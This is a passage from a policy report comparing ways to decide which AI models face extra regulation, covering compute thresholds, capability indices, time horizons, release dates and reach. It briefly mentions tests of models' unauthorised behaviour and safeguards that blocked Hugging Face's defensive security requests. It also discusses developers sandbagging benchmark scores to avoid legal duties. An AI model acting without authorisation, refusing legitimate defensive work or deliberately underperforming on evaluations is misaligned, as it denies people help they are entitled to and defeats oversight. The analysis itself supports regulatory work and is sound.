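The Commission also leaves out evaluations, as well as research experiments that helped only because people learned from them.

The choice of which compute to count can decide whether the same model is above or below the threshold. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training, 1 × 10²⁴ on post-training and 3 × 10²⁴ on generating private synthetic data, of which it keeps a tenth. It spends another 1 × 10²⁴ on a reward model, and uses a teacher model that took 4 × 10²⁵ to train. Under the Commission's rules the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, just above the EU threshold. Counting only the synthetic data that the developer kept would give 8.3 × 10²⁴, and the US method would give 8 × 10²⁴. Adding the reward model and the teacher to the Commission's total would bring it to 5.2 × 10²⁵.

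The exceptions also let developers lower the compute total without lowering the hazard. In this example, publishing the synthetic data would take 3 × 10²⁴ off the Commission's total. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. Few developers may want to publish, since competitors could then use the data. Still, Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of cumulative compute gives developers an incentive to design training that technically complies with the rule but avoids its purpose.

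Leaving out the teacher model's compute is the most debatable exception. According to Epoch AI, the teacher's training largely determines what the student can learn. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. But if a teacher trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP had ten students, adding its compute to each student's total would count 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for computation that happened once. A developer that distils from a competitor's closed model also wouldn't know what figure to add. A regulator could instead require developers to disclose the teacher model, which would show when a low-compute student deserves a closer look without distorting its compute total.

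Erben and colleagues propose a different rule for synthetic data from the Commission's. They would count the compute used to generate data if the data depends on the current state of the model in training, and exclude it if other developers could reuse the data. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, which learned by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and training on that move took about 10¹¹. Counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute. Reinforcement learning for language models is similar, since the model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from their scores.

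Expert advice on whether to count post-training compute changed within a year. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% (14% in the largest typical case they knew of), and that measuring every fine-tuned version would be impractical. A year later, in the study for the Commission's research centre, Heim and three co-authors recommended counting everything that directly updates the final model's parameters. By then DeepSeek had spent about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. Heim and the co-authors write that they would probably not have anticipated this shift a year earlier.

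### Fine-tuning by others

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can train the model further. Freshfields, a law firm, explains that the Commission treats someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes the change is significant if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

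One-third of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning, at 1% of pre-training compute, would fall far below this, which spares thousands of small developers from the duties of a provider. But the test would also miss some very large changes in capability. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from an existing base model by reinforcement learning, and its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71%. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning used one-fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. An outside company that did the same to a published model would be below the one-third threshold.

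### The case for compute and the objections

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first filter because it is available early, verifiable and hard to game. It also rises with cost. In 2024 they estimated the chip cost of a final training run at roughly $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶, so a high threshold excludes most start-ups and university groups.

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), published by the AI developer Cohere, adapts this essay into a briefing for policymakers. Hooker headed the Cohere research lab that produced the briefing, so the two are not independent critiques.

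Better data, fine-tuning and new architectures can all make a model more capable without a matching increase in compute. Cohere lists small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Llama 3 8B over Falcon 180B and Aya 23 8B over BLOOM 176B. These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because the numbers in the names are parameter counts, and a small model may have used more compute than a larger one, as the Commission's examples show. Still, some of the newer models probably did outperform older ones that used more compute, since the older ones were trained with worse data and methods.

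Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a filter doesn't need to rank every model correctly. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a commentary from the time of GPT-4, accepts that small models sometimes outperform larger ones, but points out that the most advanced language models had consistently used the most compute. If new dangers appear first in those models, a compute threshold will catch them. This answers the objection about Falcon and BLOOM, neither of which was near the frontier when smaller models beat it. The argument is much less helpful once a dangerous ability is no longer new, because later developers can reach it with less compute.

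Cohere also cites cases of inverse scaling, in which more compute makes a model worse at a task. Heim and Koessler reply that performance on some of these tasks improved again with further scaling. This weakens the objection, but a regulator interested in a particular ability still can't assume that it rises steadily with compute.

The critique's other main objection is to the link between capability and risk. Training data may contain toxic or sensitive material, developers may train a model to be safer, and the same model can be harmless in a historical archive and dangerous in a hospital. Cohere compares compute thresholds to judging electrical danger by wattage, without asking whether the current goes to a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. Heim and Koessler agree about deployment. They think most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute, and that rules on particular uses should deal with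 harms such as discrimination in hiring. The objection about deployment is therefore strongest against a law that uses only a compute threshold. The points about safety training and harmful data are harder to dismiss, because both change how the model itself tends to behave, and compute measures neither.

Both sides cite thresholds in other industries. Heim and Koessler note that the EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, and that US environmental regulators investigate a contaminant further only if its concentration exceeds a set level. Cohere answers that thresholds work in fields like medicine and aviation because the link between the measured quantity and the harm is direct and well supported by evidence. The Digital Services Act is probably the closest parallel for AI. A platform's user numbers are weak evidence of whether it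 is harmful, but they are a reasonable way to decide which platforms have to investigate.

Strict attention to high-compute models could also take staff and money away from work on existing harms, such as bias and misinformation. How serious this problem is depends on the requirements for models above the threshold. Notifying the regulator takes little effort, but compulsory testing could take up a large part of a small safety team's time.

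Cohere's final complaint was that the rules did not specify how to count FLOP for mixtures of experts, chains of models or training shared among several organisations. The Commission has since answered part of this complaint for the EU. It counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, and requires developers who merge models to include the compute that trained the weights they combine. Cohere asked for clearer definitions and additional criteria, but did not call for abandoning compute altogether. The remaining disagreement is about how informative training compute still is.

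### Reasoning training

A FLOP total counts every operation equally, but some operations are more useful than others. The clearest evidence is reasoning training, a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through problems at length. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1, in its high-effort setting, scored 77%. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the scores were 50% and 95%. Epoch AI estimates that o1's reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training.

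Ten per cent more pre-training would have reduced the loss above the floor by only about 0.5%, according to the scaling law from the first section with the same illustrative exponent of 0.05.

The comparison between o1 and GPT-4o is uncertain because OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and the compute figures are Epoch AI's best guesses. Some of o1's 29-point advantage also comes from computation at run time, since it spends longer on each question. R1-Zero is better evidence about training because DeepSeek disclosed more, but its result is from competition mathematics, where software can easily check the answers. Neither case shows that reasoning training adds as much to other abilities, such as giving practical help with a pathogen.

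A regulator might try to correct the total by giving post-training compute a higher weight. Research cited by Heim and Koessler found that enhancements after pre-training could be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If post-training added 10% to compute and were worth a fivefold increase, each post-training operation would be worth (5 − 1) / 0.1 = 40 pre-training operations. But this weight would vary with the training method, the strength of the base model and the quality of the reward model, and Epoch AI stresses that nobody understands well how these interact.

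In 2025 Epoch AI reported that the compute used for reasoning training had grown about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and might soon make up most of the total. At those rates, reasoning compute that started at 10% of pre-training compute would catch up in about five months. It can't have kept growing that fast for long, because developers would have run out of chips. Developers of the leading closed models don't publish the split, so it isn't publicly known whether reasoning training now uses more compute than pre-training. If it does, a rule that counts only pre-training misses most of the compute, and a rule that counts all training compute may track capability somewhat better than it did when a small amount of reasoning training had such a large effect.

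OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 was more capable but probably used less training compute, with a greater share in post-training. The compute comparison is an outside judgement, because OpenAI published neither total. If it is correct, ranking the two models by compute puts the less capable one first, even though the same company released them six months apart. Both models would probably still have exceeded a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so compute can work as a filter for frontier models even when it ranks them incorrectly.

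Two of the proposals by Erben and colleagues look weaker in this light. To reduce paperwork, they would let developers leave operations out of detailed tracking if they total less than 20% of the compute, unless the regulator asks for them. Reasoning training on the scale of o1's would fit within that allowance. They also suggest that regulators look for under-reporting by checking which models perform unusually well for their declared compute. But a model with a small, effective stage of reasoning training would also stand out, even if its developer had reported every operation. The check would still help regulators find models that need attention, but it would be poor evidence of deliberate under-reporting.

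### Tools and inference compute

Some improvements in capability need no further training. Epoch AI shows that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, performed much better with tools than without them, although its training compute was the same. Anthropic's Claude Code makes Claude models better at programming by connecting them to external tools and databases. Using more inference compute for longer reasoning or repeated sampling also improves performance.

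Inference on a task like these uses very little compute compared with training. Running a model requires only the forward pass, which takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. Suppose a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B processed 100 million tokens, the most that AISI allowed per attempt on its simulated company network. Leaving aside the extra compute needed for long inputs, this would take 2 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ ≈ 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than one part in 400,000 of the compute used to train the model. Yet AISI found that models kept making progress as their token budgets grew. Adding a task's inference compute to the training total would therefore barely change the total, even if that compute greatly improved the model's performance on the task.

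Ansari finds that the existing compute thresholds impose no duties based on inference compute. Extending them would be awkward, because whoever runs a model decides how much inference compute to use, often long after the model's release. A developer could report the most it plans to offer, but if it publishes the weights, it can't control how much others use. Evaluators can measure the effect of inference compute more directly by testing each model at several token budgets, with the tools its users are likely to have.

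## Measuring capability

Capability is a more direct indicator of hazard than training compute, and a capability score can correctly rank models that compute ranks wrongly. GPT-4.5 probably used more training compute than GPT-5, but Epoch AI scores it at about 138 and GPT-5 at 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests. The index also distinguishes between two DeepSeek models that share a base model. The reasoning model R1 scores about 140, and DeepSeek-V3, which had much less reasoning training, scores 133.

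No single benchmark can measure capability for long. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, usually the percentage a model gets right. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models get nearly everything right and their scores barely differ. Testers also run different benchmarks on different models, so a capability index has to compare models that may have no test in common.

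### From many benchmarks to one score

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted a method from educational testing, where examiners compare students who took different exams. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The slope α sets how steeply the score rises as capability increases relative to difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

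Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. For a model at 150, GPT-5's value, the calculation is

0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.966, and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.966)) ≈ 0.72

so the expected score is 72%. On WeirdML, a benchmark with the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, the same model should score 59%.

Researchers observe only the scores, so Ho and colleagues estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. They used 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs. The method works despite these gaps because the benchmarks have models in common. If models A and B share one benchmark, and B and C share another, all three can be placed on one scale. That scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets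 Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to them.

Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version of the fit, which gives each model a range of plausible values. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores near the extremes carry little information. Epoch AI's *Overview* counted 41 benchmarks in mid-2026. The table gives some of the values Epoch AI published in September 2026.

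| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

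The index clearly separates the 2026 leaders from GPT-5 but can't rank the last three against each other. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* reports that by November the highest score among 242 tracked models was 173. It puts GPT-5.2 at 155, up from 153.3 in September, although the model had not changed. Every new benchmark or model alters the joint fit, which slightly shifts all the other values. This is harmless for research, but under a law with a threshold of 154, GPT-5.2 would have been below the threshold in September and above it in November. A regulator could avoid the problem by freezing the difficulties and slopes on a fixed date.

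Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number captures everything a model can do. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fit explains 71% of the variation on average (R² = 0.71). Some of the remaining variation seems to reflect specialisation. Several Claude models do better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench.

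Because the fit uses no information about compute or release dates, researchers can test either as a predictor of the index without circularity. Ho and colleagues also use the index to estimate algorithmic progress. In *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne reports that Anthropic adopted the method for its risk evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview.

### A capability test for the EU

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act does not specify how to measure them. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) developed a method for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service.

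The regulator would start with a table of models and their benchmark scores. The worked example has more than 30 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), the hardest level of MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The regulator standardises each column, subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread, so that no benchmark dominates because of its units. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this first component as general capability. In their example it comes to

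score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The threshold is the score of a reference model that the regulator considers borderline. As an illustration, the study uses GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. Suppose a new model gets 70% on MMLU-Pro, 50% on GPQA Diamond, 50% on MATH and 90% on HumanEval. Its score is 1.82 + 1.64 + 1.15 + 1.78 − 5.25 = 1.14. This is above 0.99, so the model counts as having high-impact capabilities.

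Most developers would not have to run every test. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing, and neither does one that scores below 40% on GPQA Diamond and 45% on MATH at the next stage. Only the remaining models take the expensive tests, which in the full proposal include parts of SWE-bench Verified and of MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning work. Hobbhahn and colleagues say the percentages are illustrative.

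This method is easier to explain and to check with a calculator than Epoch AI's, but it needs results for every model on every benchmark in the table. A model with perfect results on every benchmark would score 2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98 − 5.25 = 4.90, and no later model could score higher until the regulator changed the tests.

For this reason the study recommends reviewing the benchmarks, thresholds and test instructions every six months. It counts a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models come within one percentage point of the ceiling, which the regulator may lower if some questions are faulty. Two of the four benchmarks in the equation were already doubtful in 2025, when Hobbhahn and colleagues thought HumanEval might well be saturated and MMLU-Pro nearly so. GPQA Diamond is now doubtful too. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic considered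 it saturated at 94%, and by November 2026 the best score Epoch AI listed was 97%. Under the study's rule, though, a regulator would still have to lower the ceiling before retiring the benchmark. The best listed score for SWE-bench Verified was 83%, but this doesn't prove there is room for improvement, because faulty tasks can hold the achievable maximum well below 100%.

Saturation matters less for this test than for a ranking of the best models, because a benchmark on which every leading model scores 95% can still show whether a smaller model has reached GPT-4o's level. A saturated benchmark stops working if the threshold rises with the frontier, as the AI Act's definition implies it should. GPT-4o is out of date as the reference, because Epoch AI puts Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model, at 142, about 13 points above it.

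### Time horizons

An index value of 150 means nothing by itself. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a more intuitive measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs, regardless of how long the model takes.

To estimate it, researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve to its success rate as tasks get longer:

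chance of success = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls with length. With h = 60 minutes and β = 0.69, a model has a 50% chance on a one-hour task, 80% on a 15-minute task and 20% on a four-hour one. The same model therefore has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes. A rule that used time horizons would have to specify the success rate.

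Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability scale could predict METR's horizons. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon using about 60% of the models, then checked it on the others, and found R² = 0.85. Single benchmarks mostly did worse, with a median of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. The fitted line is

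horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

On the paper's original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula gives them time horizons of about 4 minutes and 3 hours.

This agreement makes it more likely that both measures pick up something real, but they aren't independent, because METR's tasks are mostly software work, which also features heavily in the benchmarks. The measures also differ on the size and timing of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in the time horizon to October 2024.

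Time horizons can't be measured reliably for the newest models. In May 2026, METR wrote in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need tasks long enough for it to fail often. If it completes nearly all of them, the 50% point lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve and on a few very long tasks. The index can't substitute for these missing measurements. Epoch AI explains that when the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the horizon. If that still held, a model at 173 would have a horizon 2^(23/5) ≈ 24 times GPT-5's, or about 73 hours, but METR couldn't check that estimate with its current tasks.

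### From general capability to hazard

None of these measures directly tests for dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* states that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. How well general capability indicates risk therefore depends on how closely it correlates with dangerous abilities.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability and training compute. If a benchmark measures dangerous knowledge, a strong correlation supports using a capability index as a risk indicator, since a higher value then signals more hazard. But if the benchmark rewards good behaviour, such as truthful answers, a strong correlation means that more capable models look safer. An overall correlation between capability and safety would mix these two cases.

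CyScenarioBench, a hacking benchmark made by Irregular, measures how often a model completes an entire simulated attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects the published results for recent models, and four of those results can be compared with the general index.

| Model | General ECI | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 152.6 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 0% |
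| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 16.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 162.5 (value for Claude Fable 5) | 36.7% |

Mythos 5 has no general score of its own, but Fable 5 appears to be the same model with stronger safeguards. The correlation is above 0.99, but it is not conclusive, because there are only four models, two of them at zero, and release date would also put them in the right order.

There is a further reason not to be carried away by high correlations. Suppose a model's hacking ability equals its general capability plus a specialisation that varies independently from model to model. Then

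correlation = s_C / √(s_C² + s_S²)

where s_C is the spread (standard deviation) of general capability among the models and s_S is the spread of specialisation. Let s_S be 4 points, an invented figure. Among models of every size and age, s_C might be 15, which gives a correlation of 0.97. Among this year's leading models it might be 3, and the correlation falls to 0.6. Epoch AI's September table runs from 54 to 162, so almost any ability will correlate with the index across the whole of it. A regulator deciding between models a few points apart is in the second situation.

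Epoch AI has built a separate index for hacking, the Cyber ECI, which now draws on 34 additional benchmarks. In June 2026, when it drew on about fifteen, it put Claude Mythos Preview around 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). Several of the tests first used to compare the two models were close to saturation, which hid much of the gap between them. For a regulator worried about cyberattacks, a hacking index is more suitable than the general one. However, Epoch AI scales all its domain indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show whether hacking ability is growing faster than ability in general.

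Even "hacking ability" may be too broad. Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits, code that takes advantage of software weaknesses, but it is less clear how much better it was at finding those weaknesses. The start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. On the heavily audited code library curl, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Recognising a flaw is easier than searching a large codebase for it, so AISLE's claim doesn't show that the small models match Mythos Preview. Still, models far below any plausible threshold on the general index may already pose part of the hazard.

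There is less evidence for biology. Leading models from mid-2025 scored between about 143 and 150 on the index, yet in the trial by Hong and colleagues, AI from that period gave novices no detectable advantage in completing a laboratory sequence. For unauthorised behaviour, it is unclear even whether more capable models behave better or worse, since AISI's and OpenAI's tests ranked GPT-6 Astra and the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders. The general index therefore has some support as an indicator of hacking ability, at least when models' scores differ widely, but much less as an indicator of the other hazards.

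### Tools, effort and safeguards

A model's capability score also depends on how testers run it, including the effort setting, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model scores on the company's Intelligence Index ranging from 43 at the lowest effort setting to 57 at the highest.

The harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory, can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which humans can solve (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Astra scored 63% on it with the standard harness and 99.9% with a more powerful one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Fortune also found that several scores OpenAI published for Astra and Sol changed around the launch, which OpenAI called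 normal checking. Epoch AI attributes discrepancies between its results and other testers' to evaluation settings, and adds that testers often don't report their prompts or temperature (how random the answers are).

Hobbhahn and colleagues would fix the test conditions in advance. Models would answer the question-based tests without worked examples, testers would average three runs on most of them, and programming agents would get the same basic tools. They argue that setting a threshold requires only relative differences between models, not each model's best possible performance. This is reasonable for deciding which models deserve a closer look. But a skilled attacker won't use the standard set-up, and a better set-up may help some models more than others, so a regulator who wants to estimate hazard also needs results from the strongest one.

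Safeguards can also distort capability scores. When Claude Fable 5's filters flagged a prompt sent through Anthropic's programming interface, the evaluator could either count the refusal as a failure or let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of the tasks in the Intelligence Index. Either way, the score doesn't reflect Fable 5 alone. On one programming benchmark, the filters blocked the tasks altogether. Anthropic's published scores for the later Claude Fable 5.2 also come mostly from runs with safeguards on. These scores are useful to customers, but a regulator estimating hazard would need scores with the safeguards off.

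### Timing and gaming

Nobody can measure a model's capability before the model exists. Developers can test partly trained versions, but the results can understate the capability of later ones. For example, an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

Benchmark questions can also leak into training data, which lets a model reproduce answers it couldn't have worked out. Developers may optimise for well-known benchmarks too, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. Private questions help, and Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator could keep hidden test sets, but they also want developers to be able to assess their own models, which requires public questions. A sensible compromise would be for developers to screen their own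 models on public questions and for the regulator to check borderline cases on private ones.

Once a high score triggers legal duties, developers have a reason to score badly. The model in the earlier example scored 1.14 against a threshold of 0.99. If its developer lowered the GPQA Diamond result from 50% to 45%, the total would fall to 0.97 and the duties would not apply. Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that a poor score damages a developer's reputation, that the rules would forbid training on the test questions, and that statistical checks or whistleblowers could expose cheating. They would also let the regulator's result override the developer's if the regulator got substantially better performance by the same method. This last safeguard seems the most dependable. Losing five points on one benchmark may do little harm to a developer's reputation, and a company that sells specialised models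 to a few clients may not care about public rankings.

Saturation is easier to handle than it was a few years ago, because an index can add new benchmarks as scores on old ones near the maximum. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports seven additions to the index in early July alone. But this works only if new benchmarks arrive as quickly as old ones saturate. In June Epoch AI named ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for a browser's software, as one of the new benchmarks that still left ample room for higher scores. In September OpenAI claimed 100% on it in *GPT-6 Astra*.

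If the supply of harder benchmarks falls behind, the index becomes less reliable at separating the strongest models. Under its formula, moving from 145 to 155 raises the expected ARC-AGI score from 48% to 88%, but moving from 160 to 170 raises it only from 96% to 99%, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide. The intervals in Epoch AI's September table are already wider for higher-scoring models: 2.3 points for GPT-5.1, which is near 150, and 6.4 for Claude Fable 5. Some of that widening comes from fixing GPT-5 at exactly 150, which makes the scores of models close to it look more certain.

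## Measuring release date, reach and developer size

Training compute and capability scores depend on technical information about how a developer trained a model or how it performs in controlled tests. Other indicators need no technical access. Anyone can look up a model's release date, and a regulator can ask how many people use the model or how much its developer spends.

### Release date

Release date does not itself make a system more capable, but it correlates with almost every input to capability, including better post-training methods, which a FLOP count largely leaves out.

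A model can have several dates. Epoch AI dates the announcement of OpenAI's o3 to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, also have a date when the developer publishes the weights. The research firm RedMonk found that the delay between announcement and publication is growing, according to the Japanese technology site @IT in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days for Llama 3.1. The publication date of the weights matters most for exposure, because the developer can't take the model back after that.

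Developers settle a model's exact release date only near the end of development, which is too late for a rule on training. Release date also can't distinguish a small model from a frontier model that comes out on the same day. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, which score 150.0, 145.6 and 141.0 on Epoch AI's capability index. DeepSeek released V4-Pro and V4-Flash together in April 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that V4-Pro used about four times as much training compute as V4-Flash. Newer models can also be weaker than older ones. GPT-5 nano came out almost four months after o3 but scores lower than o3's 147.3.

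A rule that covered every model released after a certain date would include many harmless ones. Developers could also avoid the rule by releasing a model early or by presenting a new model as an update to an old one.

### Model age

Model age is the time that has passed since release. It is easy to confuse with release date because, on any given day,

model age = today's date − release date

If a researcher tests many models' safeguards on one day and the older models are easier to break, their safeguards may have been weaker from the start, or attackers may have had longer to find ways around them. The results can't distinguish these explanations, because each model's age on that day is determined by its release date. The researcher has to test the same model at different ages. If the best publicly known attacks succeeded 5% of the time at release and 30% a year later, and the developer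 had changed nothing, the increase would be an effect of age.

A model's age affects its risk more than its hazard. Risk can rise over time because users share jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), developers may stop updating their filters, and copies of open weights accumulate. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that attacks on widely used systems change constantly, so keeping them safe requires continuous monitoring. Hazard can also rise if new tools let an old model do more. But risk may fall as developers fix jailbreaks and defenders repair the software weaknesses that the model could once exploit. Age is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, though it is a reason to test the model again.

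### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Developers of closed models have some control over who uses a new capability. That control weakens once an open-weight model can do the same things, because anyone with the weights can remove its safeguards. The open-weight lag is the time open-weight models take to match closed ones. Epoch AI estimated that it averaged four months for January to May 2026, with an average difference between closed and open-weight models of 8 points on the capability index (90% interval: 7 to 11).

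For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. It then averaged the number of days between the two dates. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so by a direct comparison of scores, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it was released. Epoch AI's test is more lenient, because it counts an open model as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of random resamples of the benchmark data. Requiring a higher score outright raises the average lag from four months to six.

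Other estimates vary with the skill and the models:

- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's hacking index, on which GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model.
- Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate of 4.4 months from Mozilla, which fitted METR's time-horizon data. Mozilla advocates for open models.
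- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier in December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, perhaps because makers of open-weight models optimise for the public ones. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best models, which hides part of their lead.

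If a dangerous hacking ability first appeared in a closed model on 1 January, a regulator using the 6- to 7-month estimate would expect open-weight models to reach a similar level in July. A year-long investigation would finish after the ability had spread. The forecast is rough because two models with the same index score can differ in a particular dangerous skill.

Someone who has a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. Tom's Hardware reports that the files for Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 accelerator chips. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. Well-funded attackers can rent the hardware, so the hardware requirement mainly limits amateurs.

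Wider access also helps defenders. According to @IT, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tried to use closed frontier models for help when it came under attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It used an open-weight GLM model instead.

### Reach

Reach measures exposure, which comes much later in the chain. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot but excludes those who only read an article it wrote. If indirect exposure counted, the major models would reach nearly every internet user.

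Under their proposal, whoever makes a model available would report three numbers each month:

- registered users who sent the model more than N requests through a website or app
- unique internet addresses that sent more than N requests without registering
- users who made more than N requests through an API, the interface that lets other software use the model

N should be above 1, to leave out people who tried the model once, but low enough to include casual users. The regulator would add up each model's figures across all the companies that offer it.

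Counting API customers can greatly understate a model's reach because one customer may run an app with millions of users. Suppose a developer reports 3 million registered users and 2,000 API customers, and one of those customers runs an app with 5 million users. The developer's figures add up to about 3 million, and the app company's report brings the total to about 8 million. If a million people use both services, the correct figure is about 7 million. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect overall, but here it inflates the total by 14%, which would matter for a model near the threshold.

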